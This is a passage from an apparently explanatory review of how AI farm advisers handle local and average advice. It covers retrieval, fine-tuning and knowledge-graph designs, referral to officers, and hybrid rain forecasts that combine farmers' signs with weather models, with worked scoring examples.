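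Two questions, each asked once by two people, can't establish how a model usually behaves, and Heeg and Kadir acknowledge that people normally use ChatGPT over longer conversations. A gardener who mentioned heavy Ontario clay would probably have received a more specific answer. Developers can also train a model to ask for missing details. Reza and colleagues' collection includes nearly 17,000 examples in which the right response to an incomplete question is to request the most useful missing fact, such as the crop. They also found that further training on ordinary questions and answers made a model less likely to ask, so developers would have to train for this separately.

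If the model asks, a farmer with the uncle's sense of touch can report that the soil is still too wet, and the model can take that into account even though it can't feel the soil itself. A beginner who has never felt the difference can't report this and needs someone like the uncle.

### True on average, wrong for this farm

A regional filter like the one Fanuel and colleagues built can keep out some advice meant for other places. But *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* (2026) notes that approved products and planting calendars vary a great deal even within a country. There is also variation between neighbouring farms, and even between fields on the same farm.

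Human advisers give average advice too. The Kano agent who recommended six bags of fertiliser per hectare gave farmers something they could act on, but the rate would be the same for every field in the state. An invented example shows how such advice can be right on average and still lose some farmers money.

Ten families each grow one hectare of maize, which sells for $0.25 a kilogram. An adviser tells each family to apply two bags of fertiliser, at a total cost of $90 per family. Six have soil that responds well to fertiliser. The other four have degraded soil. It has lost so much organic matter that it holds little water, or it has become too acid or too short of some other nutrient for the maize to use the fertiliser.

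| Per hectare | Responsive soil | Degraded soil |
|---|---|---|
| Extra maize from two bags | 900 kg | 200 kg |
| Value of the extra maize | $225 | $50 |
| Cost of the fertiliser | $90 | $90 |
| Profit or loss | +$135 | −$40 |

The profit is the extra maize times its price, minus the cost of the fertiliser, so a family needs 360 kilograms of extra maize to break even. Across the ten farms, the average yield gain is 620 kilograms and the average profit is $65. A researcher who ran a trial in this village and looked only at the average would recommend the two bags, and four families would lose $40 each by following the advice.

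If the adviser could identify those four farms and tell their owners to save their money, the average profit would rise to $81. The owners can often help identify them, because they know which field has had no manure for ten years and where last year's fertiliser seemed to do nothing. On these farms, better advice might be to build up the soil with manure for a few seasons first.

Prices vary as well as soils. Suppose one of the families with responsive soil lives far from the road, pays $110 for the same two bags and gets $0.15 a kilogram for its maize. Its extra 900 kilograms are then worth $135. Subtracting the $110 leaves a profit of $25, down from $135.

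Something similar happens with hybrid maize on real farms. Farmers usually buy new hybrid seed each season because grain saved from the harvest yields less. On average, hybrid seed raised Kenyan farmers' profits considerably, yet many did not plant it, which looked like a mistake or a lack of information. The economist Tavneet Suri offered another explanation in *Selection and Comparative Advantage in Technology Adoption* (2011). Using surveys that followed the same Kenyan households over several years, Suri estimated the return separately for farmers with different histories of using hybrid seed, instead of assuming one return for everyone.

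Returns from hybrid maize differed widely. Farmers who planted hybrids every year earned a moderate return, while the gain was about zero for those who switched between hybrid and traditional seed. The farmers with the highest estimated returns from hybrids did not plant them at all. Poor roads and distance made the seed expensive for them to get, so staying with traditional maize was still a sensible choice.

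That last group never planted hybrids during the study, so its return is an estimate from Suri's statistical model. The result for the farmers who switched is more reliable because the surveys recorded them using both kinds of seed. An adviser that told every Kenyan farmer to plant hybrid maize would be right on average, but the advice would make little difference to those who switched and would not bring the seed any closer to the farmers who stood to gain most.

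### Right for the farm, but out of reach

Farmers often accept advice but lack the money or supplies to use it. In the AIEP Initiative's user survey, half of the farmers who had not applied the advice said they could not get or afford the inputs. Some of the recommendations for cassava growers in Tzachor and colleagues' test also called for inputs that were hard to get or afford. Pethe imagines a Kenyan farmer who learns from an app, after photographing her maize, that it has fall armyworm, a caterpillar that can destroy the crop, but who still needs money to treat it.

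In the Kano test, ChatGPT made this problem worse by falsely telling farmers that various government programmes could help them buy inputs, while the agent's answer was "No". A family that counts on a subsidy may order fertiliser it can't pay for, or miss the chance to borrow elsewhere before planting.

Women often face tighter limits than men. *Asking the right question* (Jones-Garcia, Singaraju and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI tools for extension often ignore smallholders' circumstances, particularly women's, because they rely on generic data and rigid measures of quality. For example, a recommendation to spray on Thursday assumes that the person asking can decide how the household spends its money and has someone to do the work.

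An adviser can avoid part of this problem by offering a cheaper version of the same remedy. *AgroAskAI* (2025) describes a system that gave solutions for both small and large farms in 16 of its test answers, such as storing water in barrels where a tank would cost too much. An adviser could also ask how much the farmer can spend. A farmer who has two fields but can afford only one bag of fertiliser needs to know which field will repay the expense, and a standard dose per hectare does not help her choose.

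### Where general science does better

Local practice is not always the better guide. Fall armyworm is native to the Americas and was new to African farmers when it appeared in West Africa in 2016. Within about two years it had spread across most of the continent. Kenyan farmers who found it in their maize in 2017 could not learn from older relatives how to recognise it or when to treat it. Scientists had studied the insect for decades, and farmers could have used their findings at once.

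Some of the general knowledge about fall armyworm began as local knowledge in Central America, where smallholders had lived with the caterpillar for generations. That knowledge still had to reach farmers in a usable form, and when Tzachor and colleagues asked ChatGPT about the pest in 2023, its advice on pesticides was ambiguous. Kenyan farmers have also dealt with fall armyworm for almost ten seasons, long enough to have learned what holds true about it on their own land.

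The climate can also change beyond anything local people remember. Collis and colleagues describe farmers whose weather no longer follows the patterns behind their traditional knowledge, and farmers in Umzimkulu and Lusikisiki said much the same about their own signs. A farmer whose rains now start a month late may do better with a current forecast than with a rule from her grandparents. But a printed planting calendar may be no better than that rule, because it is also based on past seasons.

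Farmers' usual practices may also be fairly recent and come from outside the area. Where the nearest source of advice is a pesticide dealer, farmers may routinely spray more than the crop needs. A model that gets only the broad trends right, like those in Wyckhuys's study, could still save a farmer money by prompting her to question the next spray.

In Kenya, a GPT-based adviser called Virtual Agronomist raised farmers' yields to between 1.4 and 1.9 times their previous level for $1.50 a season, according to a study that Wyckhuys cites. Wyckhuys also criticises it for recommending neonicotinoids, insecticides that harm bees, as seed coatings and sprays. But its advice is hardly generic. Collis and colleagues say it draws up tailored nutrient plans partly from soil-fertility data, the kind of information that would have spared four of the ten invented families their loss.

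## How can local knowledge be built into a language-model adviser?

In Umzimkulu, farmers sow maize once two wild greens have come up in their gardens and the spring rains have begun. Developers who want an AI farm adviser to use this rule can add it to the documents the system searches, train a model on it, or store it as a network of linked facts. They can also leave the knowledge with the people who have it, and design the system to ask farmers about their fields or put them in touch with someone nearby.

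### Documents and transcripts

The simplest method is to record a farmer explaining a local farming rule, transcribe and translate the recording, and add the text to a retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) knowledge base. The software splits the text into passages and converts each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar meanings. When a farmer asks a question, the software converts it into an embedding too, finds the passages with the closest embeddings, and gives them to the language model, which can cite their source in its answer.

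Part of the rule can get lost when the transcript is cut into passages. Fanuel and colleagues use overlapping passages of 300 tokens, or roughly 200 words. An elder who talks about sowing for ten minutes may mention potatoes in one passage and the exception for maize in another, and the search may find only the one about potatoes. The search may also miss the entire transcript, because a manual chapter on maize planting dates is much more similar to the question "When should I plant maize?" than a story about wild greens is. Fanuel and colleagues attach section headings to their passages, and an editor could do the same for the transcript, with a heading such as "When to sow maize in Umzimkulu".

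Retrieving the wrong passages can be worse than retrieving none. Fanuel and colleagues tested their system on 160 farming questions and measured how closely its answers matched reference answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. It scored 0.82 with the passages it retrieved, 0.67 with no passages, and 0.62 with random ones.

The search can also use the state of the field. *Agri-SAGE* (2026) describes a system that turns the weather forecast, the soil profile and the crop's growth stage into search terms. The system then searches the recommended practices of nearby agricultural universities, so that it recommends inputs that local farmers can get and afford. The same kind of search could find a farmer's transcript if an editor labelled it with the soil and growth stage it applies to.

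### Records that local editors control

Some local knowledge fits better in a database than in documents. *Retrieval-grounded multilingual LLM assistance for island smallholder farmers* (Tantaroudas, Karachalios and McCracken, 2026) describes an assistant for the Greek islands of Kythera and Antikythera. Local editors maintain a database of crops, seasons, traditional practices and dialect words. When a farmer asks about the olive harvest, a language model writes a database query with the crop and the month, and another model writes the answer from the records it returns. If an editor changes a harvest date, the next answer uses the new date.

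This works well for a small body of knowledge that changes often, but each practice has to fit the database's fields. The free-text search matches spelling rather than meaning, so it may find nothing if the farmer and the editor spell a dialect word differently. The islanders control the content, but an outside service runs the OpenAI models that write the answers, and the assistant can't reply when that service is down. Tantaroudas and colleagues have not yet evaluated the assistant with farmers, and they acknowledge that its connection to the local records may not always work.

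An institution can also run the whole system on its own computers. *WP4 — AI for Local-Language Farm Advisory* (Gupta, 2025) describes two prototypes at Wageningen University & Research in the Netherlands that use a small open model, Mistral 7B, and send nothing to a cloud company. The prototypes show the document and page behind each answer. On nine test questions, one expert scored their answers 4.1 out of 5 for being backed by documents, compared with 1.4 for the same model without RAG.

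The RAG prototypes could also flag limited evidence, as they did when Gupta asked about fertilising finger millet, a hardy grain that researchers have neglected. Without RAG, the model gave a confident list and invented a crop called "African catfish millet". An adviser that detects such a gap could refer the farmer to somebody who grows the crop.

A locally hosted adviser can still lack local knowledge. About 80% of the documents came from Wageningen itself, and the test questions were closer to those of a policy adviser than a farmer. Gupta's team collected more than 4,000 documents and kept 168 for one prototype and 65 for the other, on the principle that "precision beats recall", meaning that a short list of trusted sources is safer than a long list of doubtful ones. That is sensible for pesticide doses, but a single transcript from one village would probably be among the first sources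 removed.

### Fine-tuning on golden facts

Fine-tuning puts knowledge into the model itself, so developers need examples they can trust. In March 2026, Digital Green described in *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* how it builds these examples from "golden facts". Each golden fact is a single farming recommendation that experts have checked and that makes sense on its own.

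The process starts with questions that farmers have asked FarmerChat. Software groups similar questions, and Digital Green concentrates on the roughly 20% of question types that account for 70% of the traffic. Reviewers also look at unusual topics and questions where the model's confidence was low, so rarer questions have some chance of being included.

A model drafts an answer to each question. Four reviewers, who have worked as extension officers, nonprofit agronomists or trainers of lead farmers, then score the drafts for accuracy, clarity, tone, safety and relevance. They mark mistakes and write a corrected version, adding local details such as planting calendars for the Indian state of Bihar and the pesticides approved there. They exclude answers that recommend banned pesticides or leave out necessary safety instructions.

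Two reviewers independently score one in five of the question-and-answer pairs. If their scores differ by more than one point on a five-point scale, a senior agronomist decides. The agronomist also settles disputes over topics such as practices that conflict between regions. Another 10% of the queue is answers that reviewers have already scored, included to check whether their standards have shifted.

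The reviewers agreed more than 90% of the time on quantities such as dosages. They agreed less often on advice that depends on how and where people farm, such as whether to use organic or chemical methods, or when to do a job under local conditions. Digital Green attributes the lower agreement to legitimate differences between regions and methods, not to careless reviewing. When a question has more than one legitimate answer, reviewers flag and keep them all.

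Digital Green used 11,966 validated question-and-answer pairs, covering 60 crops in Bihar. A language model splits each answer into separate facts. For example, an answer might recommend 120 kilograms of urea per hectare for rice, in two doses, 21 and 45 days after transplanting, on moist soil. This becomes five facts: the amount, the split into two doses, the timing of the first dose, the timing of the second, and the need for moist soil.

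The software then merges facts that differ only in wording, which shortens the list by about 15%. It checks for contradictions in dose, timing or instruction, such as "water daily" and "avoid daily watering", and sends serious ones back to the experts. Finally, it rewrites each remaining fact as a short statement. This produced 110,723 golden facts, about nine for each answer.

During fine-tuning, a model learns to answer a question with a list of relevant facts. A second model turns the list into a friendly reply and adds safety precautions. After this training, GPT-4o Mini's test answers included about half of the expected facts, up from about a quarter.

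Adding model-generated examples did not reliably help. A version trained on about 62,000 mixed examples did worse than one trained on the 12,000 that people had checked, and worse than the model without this training. It took 130,000 examples to match the smaller set. This is mildly encouraging for local knowledge, where careful checking is more realistic than huge volume, though most villages could provide far fewer than 12,000 checked examples.

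### What splitting and scoring can do to a local practice

Splitting advice into separate facts can detach it from the condition that makes it right. Digital Green's instructions include the example of a recommendation to spray neem oil, a plant-based insecticide, against aphids during flowering. The model is supposed to record the flowering stage as a separate fact. But Digital Green also defines a golden fact as including the details a farmer needs to act on it, so the two instructions are hard to satisfy together.

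Local practices also start with a lower score. The model is instructed to rate its confidence in each fact at 0.9 to 1.0 for established science, 0.5 to 0.6 for traditional practices with mixed evidence, and 0.1 to 0.2 for anecdotes. Digital Green then drops facts rated too low from model-generated examples. The rating reflects how well authoritative sources support a practice, so a method that has worked in one village for thirty years could get a middling score because nobody has studied it.

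After training, an editor can't tell from the model which reviewer or village a fact came from, and can't simply delete the fact. Digital Green notes that pesticide approvals and pests' resistance can change within one to three years, so someone has to keep revising the facts and retraining the model. It recommends RAG where information changes often or farmers need to see the source, although it has not directly compared the two methods.

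### A network of linked concepts

A knowledge graph stores concepts and the relationships between them. For Umzimkulu, it might link the greens called *udwabaza* to the sowing season with the label "appears shortly before", and maize to the spring rains with the label "sow after". When a farmer asks about maize, the software follows the links and gives the language model the related facts. It can retrieve facts about both *udwabaza* and the rains even if no single document mentions both.

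People have to decide which concepts and relationships to include in the graph, which *AgriIR* (2026) notes takes extensive manual work. The graph leaves out stories and reasons that can't be expressed as links. A simple link is also either present or absent, whereas a farmer may see only a few of the greens. ITIKI, an African drought-forecasting system, handles such signs with fuzzy logic, which allows a statement to be partly true.

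The graph then has to work with the language model. In *Bridging agronomic science and context specific farm-level advisory through generative AI*, Gakhar, Koo and colleagues (2026) reviewed 190 sources on generative AI in agriculture, with a focus on rice in India. They found that some of the most important gaps were in the connections between parts of an advisory system, including the one between models and structured knowledge such as graphs.

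### IKTRACE and the Arctic papers

*IKTRACE* illustrates the work involved in building a graph of Indigenous knowledge from published research, though it covers Arctic wildlife, food and the environment rather than farming. The work began in January 2024 at a workshop in Cambridge Bay, Nunavut, Canada, where Inuit participants explained what muskoxen mean for their culture and livelihoods. Over nearly two years, they and researchers at Carleton University developed a system of categories with nine domains, including food, land, health and governance. The Inuit partners defined terms in their own way instead of using a ready-made scientific list.

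The researchers then ran three kinds of software on 417 publicly available papers and reports, about 31,000 pages. One program picked out names and terms for people, organisations, places and areas of knowledge. Another looked for sentences close in meaning to a category and checked whether the text presented communities as contributing knowledge or merely as being affected by something. The third, a service based on language models, filled in ten fields, such as traditional territory, Inuit law and conservation strategy. Keywords from all three went into the knowledge graph.

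An expert who works closely with Indigenous communities reviewed 20% of the names and terms and accepted 94.87% of those. This rate is high, but the task was fairly easy, since the expert was checking whether the program had recognised, say, an Inuit organisation, not whether a piece of knowledge about muskoxen was true. The figure also doesn't account for names the program missed.

Finding the right sentences was harder. Three experts reviewed 105 of the matches and judged 78% useful to communities, but only 65% correctly categorized. The researchers also noticed that the language-model service had made up or misattributed some relationships. Community members have not yet checked the results, and the graph deliberately leaves out sacred and undocumented knowledge. A farming version could make scattered studies easier for a community to find and correct, but it would not add anything that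 farmers had never told a researcher.

### Asking the farmer

A system can also learn about a field by asking the farmer. *Intent Aware Context Retrieval for Multi-Turn Agricultural Question Answering* (Vijayvargia, Nagpal and colleagues, 2025) describes Krishi Sathi, a chatbot for grape and onion growers in India. It matches the farmer's request to one of 25 purposes for grapes or 22 for onions. Each purpose has two to five associated details, such as the state, the season and the seed variety. The chatbot asks for any that are missing, usually over two or three turns, and adds them to the search.

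In one example, a farmer says his onion leaves are turning yellow. The chatbot asks where he grows the onions, which season he plants in and which variety he uses. He replies that he is in Nashik and planted the Bhima Shakti variety in the monsoon season. The chatbot suggests that too much moisture may be the cause and recommends better drainage, among other things.

The published examples include no questions about what grew in the field last year, whether the neighbours' onions are yellow too, or what the farmer thinks is wrong. An agronomist would want these details. An adviser for Umzimkulu could also ask whether the *udwabaza* greens have come up yet, which a local farmer could answer at once. But somebody has to record the rule about these greens before developers can program the question. The system also has to store the farmer's answer, or the next caller from the same village will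 have to start from the beginning.

### Sending the farmer to a person

Some knowledge, such as how to recognise the smell of mud before rain, is better left with the person who has it. An adviser could still tell a young farmer which neighbour might teach it. The system would need a list of people, what they know, which languages they speak, and whether they have agreed to take calls. Most of what the neighbour explains would never enter the system, which the neighbour may prefer. The disadvantage is the demand on the neighbour's time, since an old farmer known for judging soil well could get fifty calls in the week before planting.

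Existing systems tend to refer farmers to officials. *Pezego-HITL* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a pest adviser in Ghana. A farmer submits photographs of the damage, and the system checks a database of registered pesticides and drafts a recommendation. An extension officer in the farmer's area approves or edits the draft before the farmer sees it. The farmer can also press a button to call the officer. On average, each officer in the study looked after nearly 1,500 farmers.

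During training sessions, officers reviewed 135 of these drafts and made substantial changes to 19. In 16 of these, they changed the advice on which pesticide to use or how much, such as by adding locally sold brand names or the amount to put in a knapsack sprayer. In nine, they added tips on checking the field or weeding. This local knowledge is useful, though much of it is about the products shops sell rather than the land.

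The system stores approved recommendations, including the officers' corrections, and can reuse one when a similar case comes up. This saves the officers work and gives the next farmer a faster answer. In a simulation with 1,240 invented pest reports, Li and colleagues found that the system could answer about 60% of them this way. However, a farmer who gets a reused answer is getting advice that an officer checked for someone else's field.

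Referral also depends on the staff who answer the calls. Vijayvargia and colleagues cite a study of India's Kisan Call Centres, a government helpline for farmers, which found that staff answered 93.9% of calls effectively in Punjab but only 45.7% in Gujarat. One possible reason is that experts who speak the local languages are unevenly spread across the states.

### Right in one valley, wrong in the next

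A practice that works in one valley may fail in the next because the soil is heavier or the frost comes earlier. Several of these systems take location into account, but distance is a poor guide to how similar farming is in two places.

Fanuel and colleagues rank each passage by combining how well it matches the question with how close its place of origin is to the farmer:

final score = (1 − α) × similarity + α × 1 / (1 + d)

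Here *d* is the rescaled distance, and α sets how much location counts. When α is 0.5, similarity and location count equally. Suppose a farmer lives high on a mountainside. A passage about the neighbouring valley floor has a similarity of 0.80 and a distance of 0.1, so it scores 0.85. A passage from a distant mountain with the same soil and climate as hers has a similarity of 0.90 and a distance of 1, so it scores 0.70. The system would rank the valley passage first. Fanuel and colleagues acknowledge that their formula penalises distant places with similar growing conditions.

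The formula also can't distinguish between two valleys within the area that a document covers. A bulletin for North Carolina, where Fanuel and colleagues tested the system, gets a distance of about zero for a farmer anywhere in the state. The researchers compared their system with models that had no retrieval, not with an ordinary RAG system that ignores location, so the results don't show how much the formula contributed.

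Li and colleagues' Ghanaian system reuses an answer only when the crop, pest and growth stage all match. The location doesn't have to match exactly. It contributes 60% of a total score, and the description of the damage contributes the other 40%. The total has to reach 0.83. If the descriptions match perfectly, a location score of about 0.72 out of 1 is enough, so the system can reuse an answer some distance from the farm it was written for.

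Krishi Sathi includes the farmer's location in its search, but its developers added the documents without their labels. The search can therefore match a location such as Nashik to a passage only through the passage's own text. It also gives the model only the closest passage, so if another passage explains that the advice is different on clay, the model won't receive it.

Digital Green's rules for comparing facts split each fact into crop, property, instruction, number, timing and method, but not place. If farmers in one valley sow in early June and those in the next sow in late June, the two dates would count as a serious contradiction. An expert could notice that both are right and keep them. But if the facts go into training without the names of the valleys, the model will learn both dates with no way to choose between them. Digital Green plans to supplement a set of general facts with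 regional ones, such as local planting calendars and practices suited to particular soils. That would help with differences between regions, but neighbouring valleys would usually share the same regional facts.

### When the manual and the growers disagree

A system would need to store each local practice along with where it applies and why, as an invented example shows. A county manual recommends sowing beans within a week of the first heavy rain. Growers on one valley floor wait about two weeks, because the clay there stays waterlogged and early seed rots. The soil on the slopes above drains quickly, so the manual's advice is right there.

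A simple RAG system would probably fetch the manual, since its wording is closer to the farmer's question. If it fetched both, the language model might split the difference and suggest ten days, which nobody recommends. A better system would store the growers' practice as a record like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Practice | Wait about two weeks after the first heavy rain before sowing beans |
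| Place | The valley floor, not the slopes |
| Season | The main rains, March to May |
| Soil | Heavy clay that drains slowly |
| Reason | Seed rots in waterlogged soil |
| Source | Nine growers, interviewed in their own language in January 2026 |
| Evidence | About ten seasons of experience; in 2025, three growers sowed half a plot early and half late, and the early half came up poorly each time; no formal trial |
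| Conflicts with | The county manual: sow within a week |
| Permission | The growers' group allows its use in answers to farmers in this valley, but not publication or model training |

When somebody in the valley asks when to sow beans, the system first has to find out whether the field is on the floor or the slope, and whether water stands on it after rain. If it is on the clay, the record allows an answer along these lines:

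> The county manual says to sow within a week of the first heavy rain. On the clay at the bottom of this valley, growers usually wait about two weeks, because seed sown earlier tends to rot. This comes from their experience and a small comparison on three farms, not from a formal trial. You can check the soil by squeezing a handful from sowing depth. If it stays in a sticky lump, it is still too wet. Beans sown late can run short of water if the rains end early, so you could sow a small strip now and the rest when the soil crumbles.

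A farmer on the slope should get only the manual's advice, because the record doesn't apply to her soil. The practice might well suit a farmer with the same wet clay in the next valley, but the growers have not agreed to share it there. The system could still give him the manual's date, pass on the textbook warning that bean seed can rot in waterlogged ground, and suggest that he ask his neighbours how long they wait.

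Ordinary software should check the place, the soil and the permission before the language model receives the record. A model that receives the record might repeat it to the wrong person, even if instructed not to. The Kythera assistant already works this way with unpublished drafts and hidden prices, which the server withholds from the model.

Editors can also update the record. If a farmer on the clay waits two weeks and her beans still rot, an editor can add her result to the evidence. If a drainage ditch dries out the valley floor, the growers can withdraw the advice, and the next caller will hear only what the manual recommends.

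## Do forecasts improve when farmers' own signs are added?

Rain forecasting is the best-measured case of local knowledge in farming because anyone with a rain gauge can check a forecast of tomorrow's rain the next day. By contrast, it can take several seasons to find out whether a county manual or local growers are right about when to sow beans.

A hybrid forecast combines a forecast based on farmers' signs with one from a weather model. In trials in Ghana and Bangladesh, farmers' signs alone did about as well as some scientific forecasts and worse than others. Whether a hybrid did better than both depended largely on how the researchers combined the two forecasts.

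### How farmers read the signs

Warue, Mucheke and colleagues (2026), in *When the Emerald wood dove calls, the earth prepares to drink*, interviewed 81 people aged 65 or over in communities east of Mount Kenya. Gbangou, van Slobbe and colleagues, in *Harnessing Local Forecasting Knowledge on Weather and Climate in Ghana*, collected signs from experienced farmers in Ada East, a coastal district. These are some of the signs from the two places:

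| Sign | Place | What farmers expect |
|---|---|---|
| Frogs croak a lot | Ada East | Rain within one to three days |
| Ants carry food or eggs into their holes | Ada East | Rain within two days |
| Heavy dew from midnight to morning | Ada East | No rain the next day |
| Many stars in the sky from March | Ada East | A late start to the rainy season |
| Dragonflies touch the ground with their tails | Mount Kenya | A heavy downpour within a week |
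| Swallows arrive from mid-September | Mount Kenya | The October rains |

The elders near Mount Kenya are more confident of rain when several signs agree, such as trees in flower, restless cattle and a change in the wind. Some also go by aching joints or unusual thirst. People also use the signs to time farm work. For example, they take the swallows as a sign that it is time to prepare the land and spray the coffee.

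The same sign can mean different things in different places. In Ada East, a red circle around the moon means it may rain within three days. Near Mount Kenya, a ring around the moon signals good weather and a bumper harvest. Wageningen University & Research's *ML-CLIMATE* describes an online map of more than 1,400 signs from over 65 regions. An adviser would have to ask farmers in a new district what a sign from the map means there before applying it.

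### How researchers record the signs

In 2017, Gbangou and colleagues used interviews and group discussions to collect 22 signs for the coming days and 12 for the coming season. In 2019, 22 farmers used a web app with pictures of signs such as frogs, ants and clouds to report what they saw. The researchers turned each sighting into a forecast, using the meanings from the interviews. The farmers also measured the rain daily for 105 days with 20 simple gauges spread across their communities.

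In *DROP app*, Sutanto, Paparrizos and colleagues (2025) asked farmers in northern Ghana to forecast rain themselves. Before nine in the morning, a farmer enters in the app whether it will rain that day and roughly how much, then ticks the signs behind the forecast from a list of 14. On 16 June 2022, for example, 12 farmers sent in forecasts after noticing ants and wind. All 12 expected rain, half of them only a little. The app treats the share of farmers who expect rain as the probability of rain.

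In Ada East, the researchers tested the signs themselves, each with a fixed meaning, whereas in northern Ghana they tested the farmers' judgement, which can take in a faint sign or one that is not on the list. The northern Ghana method depends more on who takes part, and Sutanto and colleagues suspect that inexperienced farmers misread some of the signs.

### How to score a rain forecast

Each day has one of four outcomes. If the forecast was for rain, it either rained (a hit) or stayed dry (a false alarm). If the forecast was for a dry day, it either rained (a miss) or stayed dry (a correct dry forecast). Three measures follow from counting these:

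hit rate = hits / (hits + misses)

false-alarm rate = false alarms / (false alarms + correct dry forecasts)

Hanssen-Kuipers score = hit rate − false-alarm rate

Suppose a month has 10 rainy days and 20 dry ones. A farmer forecasts 8 of the rainy days correctly and wrongly predicts rain on 5 of the dry days. Her hit rate is 0.8 and her false-alarm rate is 0.25, so her Hanssen-Kuipers score, the difference between the two, is 0.55. A perfect forecaster scores 1. Someone who predicts rain every day, or never predicts it, scores 0 because the two rates are equal.

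Accuracy, the share of days a forecaster gets right, is less informative because a person who said "dry" every morning that month would be right two-thirds of the time without knowing anything about the weather.

Some of the studies also report a false-alarm *ratio*, the share of rain forecasts that turn out wrong. The farmer in the example predicted rain 13 times and was wrong 5 times, so her ratio is 0.38. The Hanssen-Kuipers score instead uses her false-alarm rate, which is 0.25.

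These measures cover only whether it rained, which is a small part of what the signs mean to the people who read them. But they apply in the same way to a forecast based on frogs and one from a weather model.

### One sign or several

Gbangou and colleagues had enough sightings to score eight signs. A ring around the sun or moon scored highest, at 0.56. The Ghana Meteorological Agency's daily forecast for the coastal zone scored 0.50, and a global model from the company meteoblue scored 0.59. The meteoblue score may overstate how well the model forecasts, because the researchers ran it for past dates and chose the most suitable version.

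Most single signs did much worse than the ring, and the average for the eight was 0.22. The signs often appeared before rain but also on many days that stayed dry. This may be partly because the researchers scored them against a single day's rain, while croaking frogs, for example, mean rain within three days. If the rain came on the second day, the frogs could count as a false alarm.

Signs did better in combination. On average, three together beat the national forecast, four beat meteoblue, and all eight scored 0.80. The researchers therefore suggest that farmers use the local forecast when they see more than three signs, and the scientific forecast when they see fewer.

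But farmers seldom see so many signs at once. Combinations with more signs occurred on fewer days, so the 0.80 comes from a small part of the 105 days. In Bangladesh, farmers reported at most two signs a day, and under the suggested rule they would have used the scientific forecast every time.

### Averaging the two forecasts

Nyadzi (2020), in *Best of Both Worlds*, compared the forecasts of 12 selected farmers in northern Ghana with those of the national weather agency over 214 days in 2017. The farmers and the agency each predicted about one in three rain events, and their seasonal forecasts were also about equally good. Older and more experienced farmers forecast more accurately, which suggests that forecasting is a skill people learn. The study left out the *sabanda*, the bearers of rain knowledge, so it doesn't show whether they would have done better than the 12.

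One in three is a low hit rate. Farmers in the DROP trial, in the same part of the country, later correctly predicted 70% of rainy days. The DROP figure comes from the majority view of a group, which may cancel out some individual mistakes.

Nyadzi's way of combining the forecasts is a weighted average of two probabilities:

hybrid probability = w × local probability + (1 − w) × scientific probability

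Here *w* is the weight of the local forecast, between 0 and 1. In an invented example, 9 of 12 farmers expect rain, a probability of 0.75, and the agency gives rain a probability of 0.35. If *w* is 0.5, the hybrid gives 0.55, so rain is slightly more likely than not. If *w* is 0.25, the hybrid gives 0.45, so a dry day is more likely.

A hybrid forecast gives a farmer one number instead of two forecasts that contradict each other. *The performance of Climate Information Service in delivering scientific, local, and hybrid weather forecasts* (Sutanto, Paparrizos and colleagues, 2024) reports that Nyadzi's hybrid did better than the scientific or the local forecast alone. But the method needs enough farmers reporting each day to give a meaningful probability, and the researchers didn't have enough in Bangladesh.

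### Predicting rain if either source does

DROP's hybrid used a simpler rule, predicting rain if more than half of the farmers did or if the weather model gave a probability above 50%. The thinking was that farmers do not see signs every day, and that each source might catch rain that the other misses.

A hybrid forecast that predicts rain whenever either source does catches at least as many rainy days as either source alone, but it also repeats every false alarm from both. For example, two independent forecasts that each have a hit rate of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.4 each score 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.40. Both miss a rainy day only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time, so the hybrid's hit rate is 0.96. Both correctly predict no rain on only 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of dry days, so the hybrid's false-alarm rate is 0.64. Its score is 0.96 − 0.64 = 0.32, lower than either forecast alone.

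More generally, if two independent forecasts have the same hit rate *h* and false-alarm rate *f*, the either-source rule gives

hybrid score = (h − f) × (2 − h − f)

The first bracket is the score of one forecast alone, so the rule helps only when the second bracket is above 1, which means that *h* and *f* add up to less than 1. This is true of cautious forecasts, where the share of rainy days missed is larger than the share of dry days wrongly forecast as rainy. When the forecasts predict rain too readily, it is better to predict rain only when both do. In the example, that would give a hit rate of 0.64, a false-alarm rate of 0.16 and a score of 0.48.

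In the DROP trial, Sutanto and colleagues scored the forecasts with farmers' rain measurements from two neighbouring communities. There were 47 rainy days, and the published scores imply about 82 dry ones. That makes it possible to work out the approximate number of days behind each score:

| Forecast | Rainy days caught, of 47 | False alarms, of 82 dry days | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Score |
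|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather model | 40 | 21 | 0.85 | 0.26 | 0.59 |
| Farmers | 33 | 20 | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| Hybrid (either source) | 43 | 31 | 0.91 | 0.38 | 0.54 |

The farmers predicted three of the seven rainy days that the weather model missed. But adding their forecasts also added ten false alarms, so the hybrid scored lower than the model alone. Requiring both sources to agree would not have helped either. That rule would have correctly predicted 30 rainy days with 10 false alarms, for a score of 0.52.

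The hybrid could still be the better forecast for some jobs. Women in these communities dry groundnuts in the sun for three to five days after the harvest, and nuts that get wet can sprout. Compared with the model alone, the hybrid would have warned them of three more rainy days, but they would also have covered the nuts ten more times when no rain came. The extra warnings are worthwhile if a soaking does more than about three times as much harm as an unnecessary precaution. The hybrid is worse for deciding when to sow, because a farmer who trusts a false forecast of rain may sow maize and lose the seed. In April 2022, some farmers there sowed after the first rain, but the second came too late and they had to buy or find seed again.

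In Bangladesh the same rule helped a little. Sutanto and colleagues collected local forecasts in five districts between October 2021 and August 2022, covering about 85 days on average. Against rain gauges, the farmers' forecasts and the weather model's both scored 0.36, and the hybrid scored 0.39. The hybrid did better because the two sources' false alarms often fell on the same days, so combining them added fewer new ones. If the sources had been independent, the hybrid should have done worse than either.

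This may be due more to the gauges than to the forecasts. The gauges stood in or near cities and airports, more than ten kilometres from the farmers. If a storm hit the village but missed the gauge, correct forecasts from a farmer and a model would both count as false alarms.

The researchers also checked the forecasts against ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a weather model. The scores were much higher, at 0.54 for the model forecasts, 0.55 for the farmers' forecasts and 0.65 for the hybrid forecasts. But ERA5 covers the country in squares about 30 kilometres wide, so it can record rain in a village where none fell.

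### Letting software learn the combination

A farmer who has used both forecasts for years would trust each at different times, perhaps the radio forecast in July and the behavior of ants in May. Machine learning can learn such patterns from records of signs, model forecasts and measured rain.

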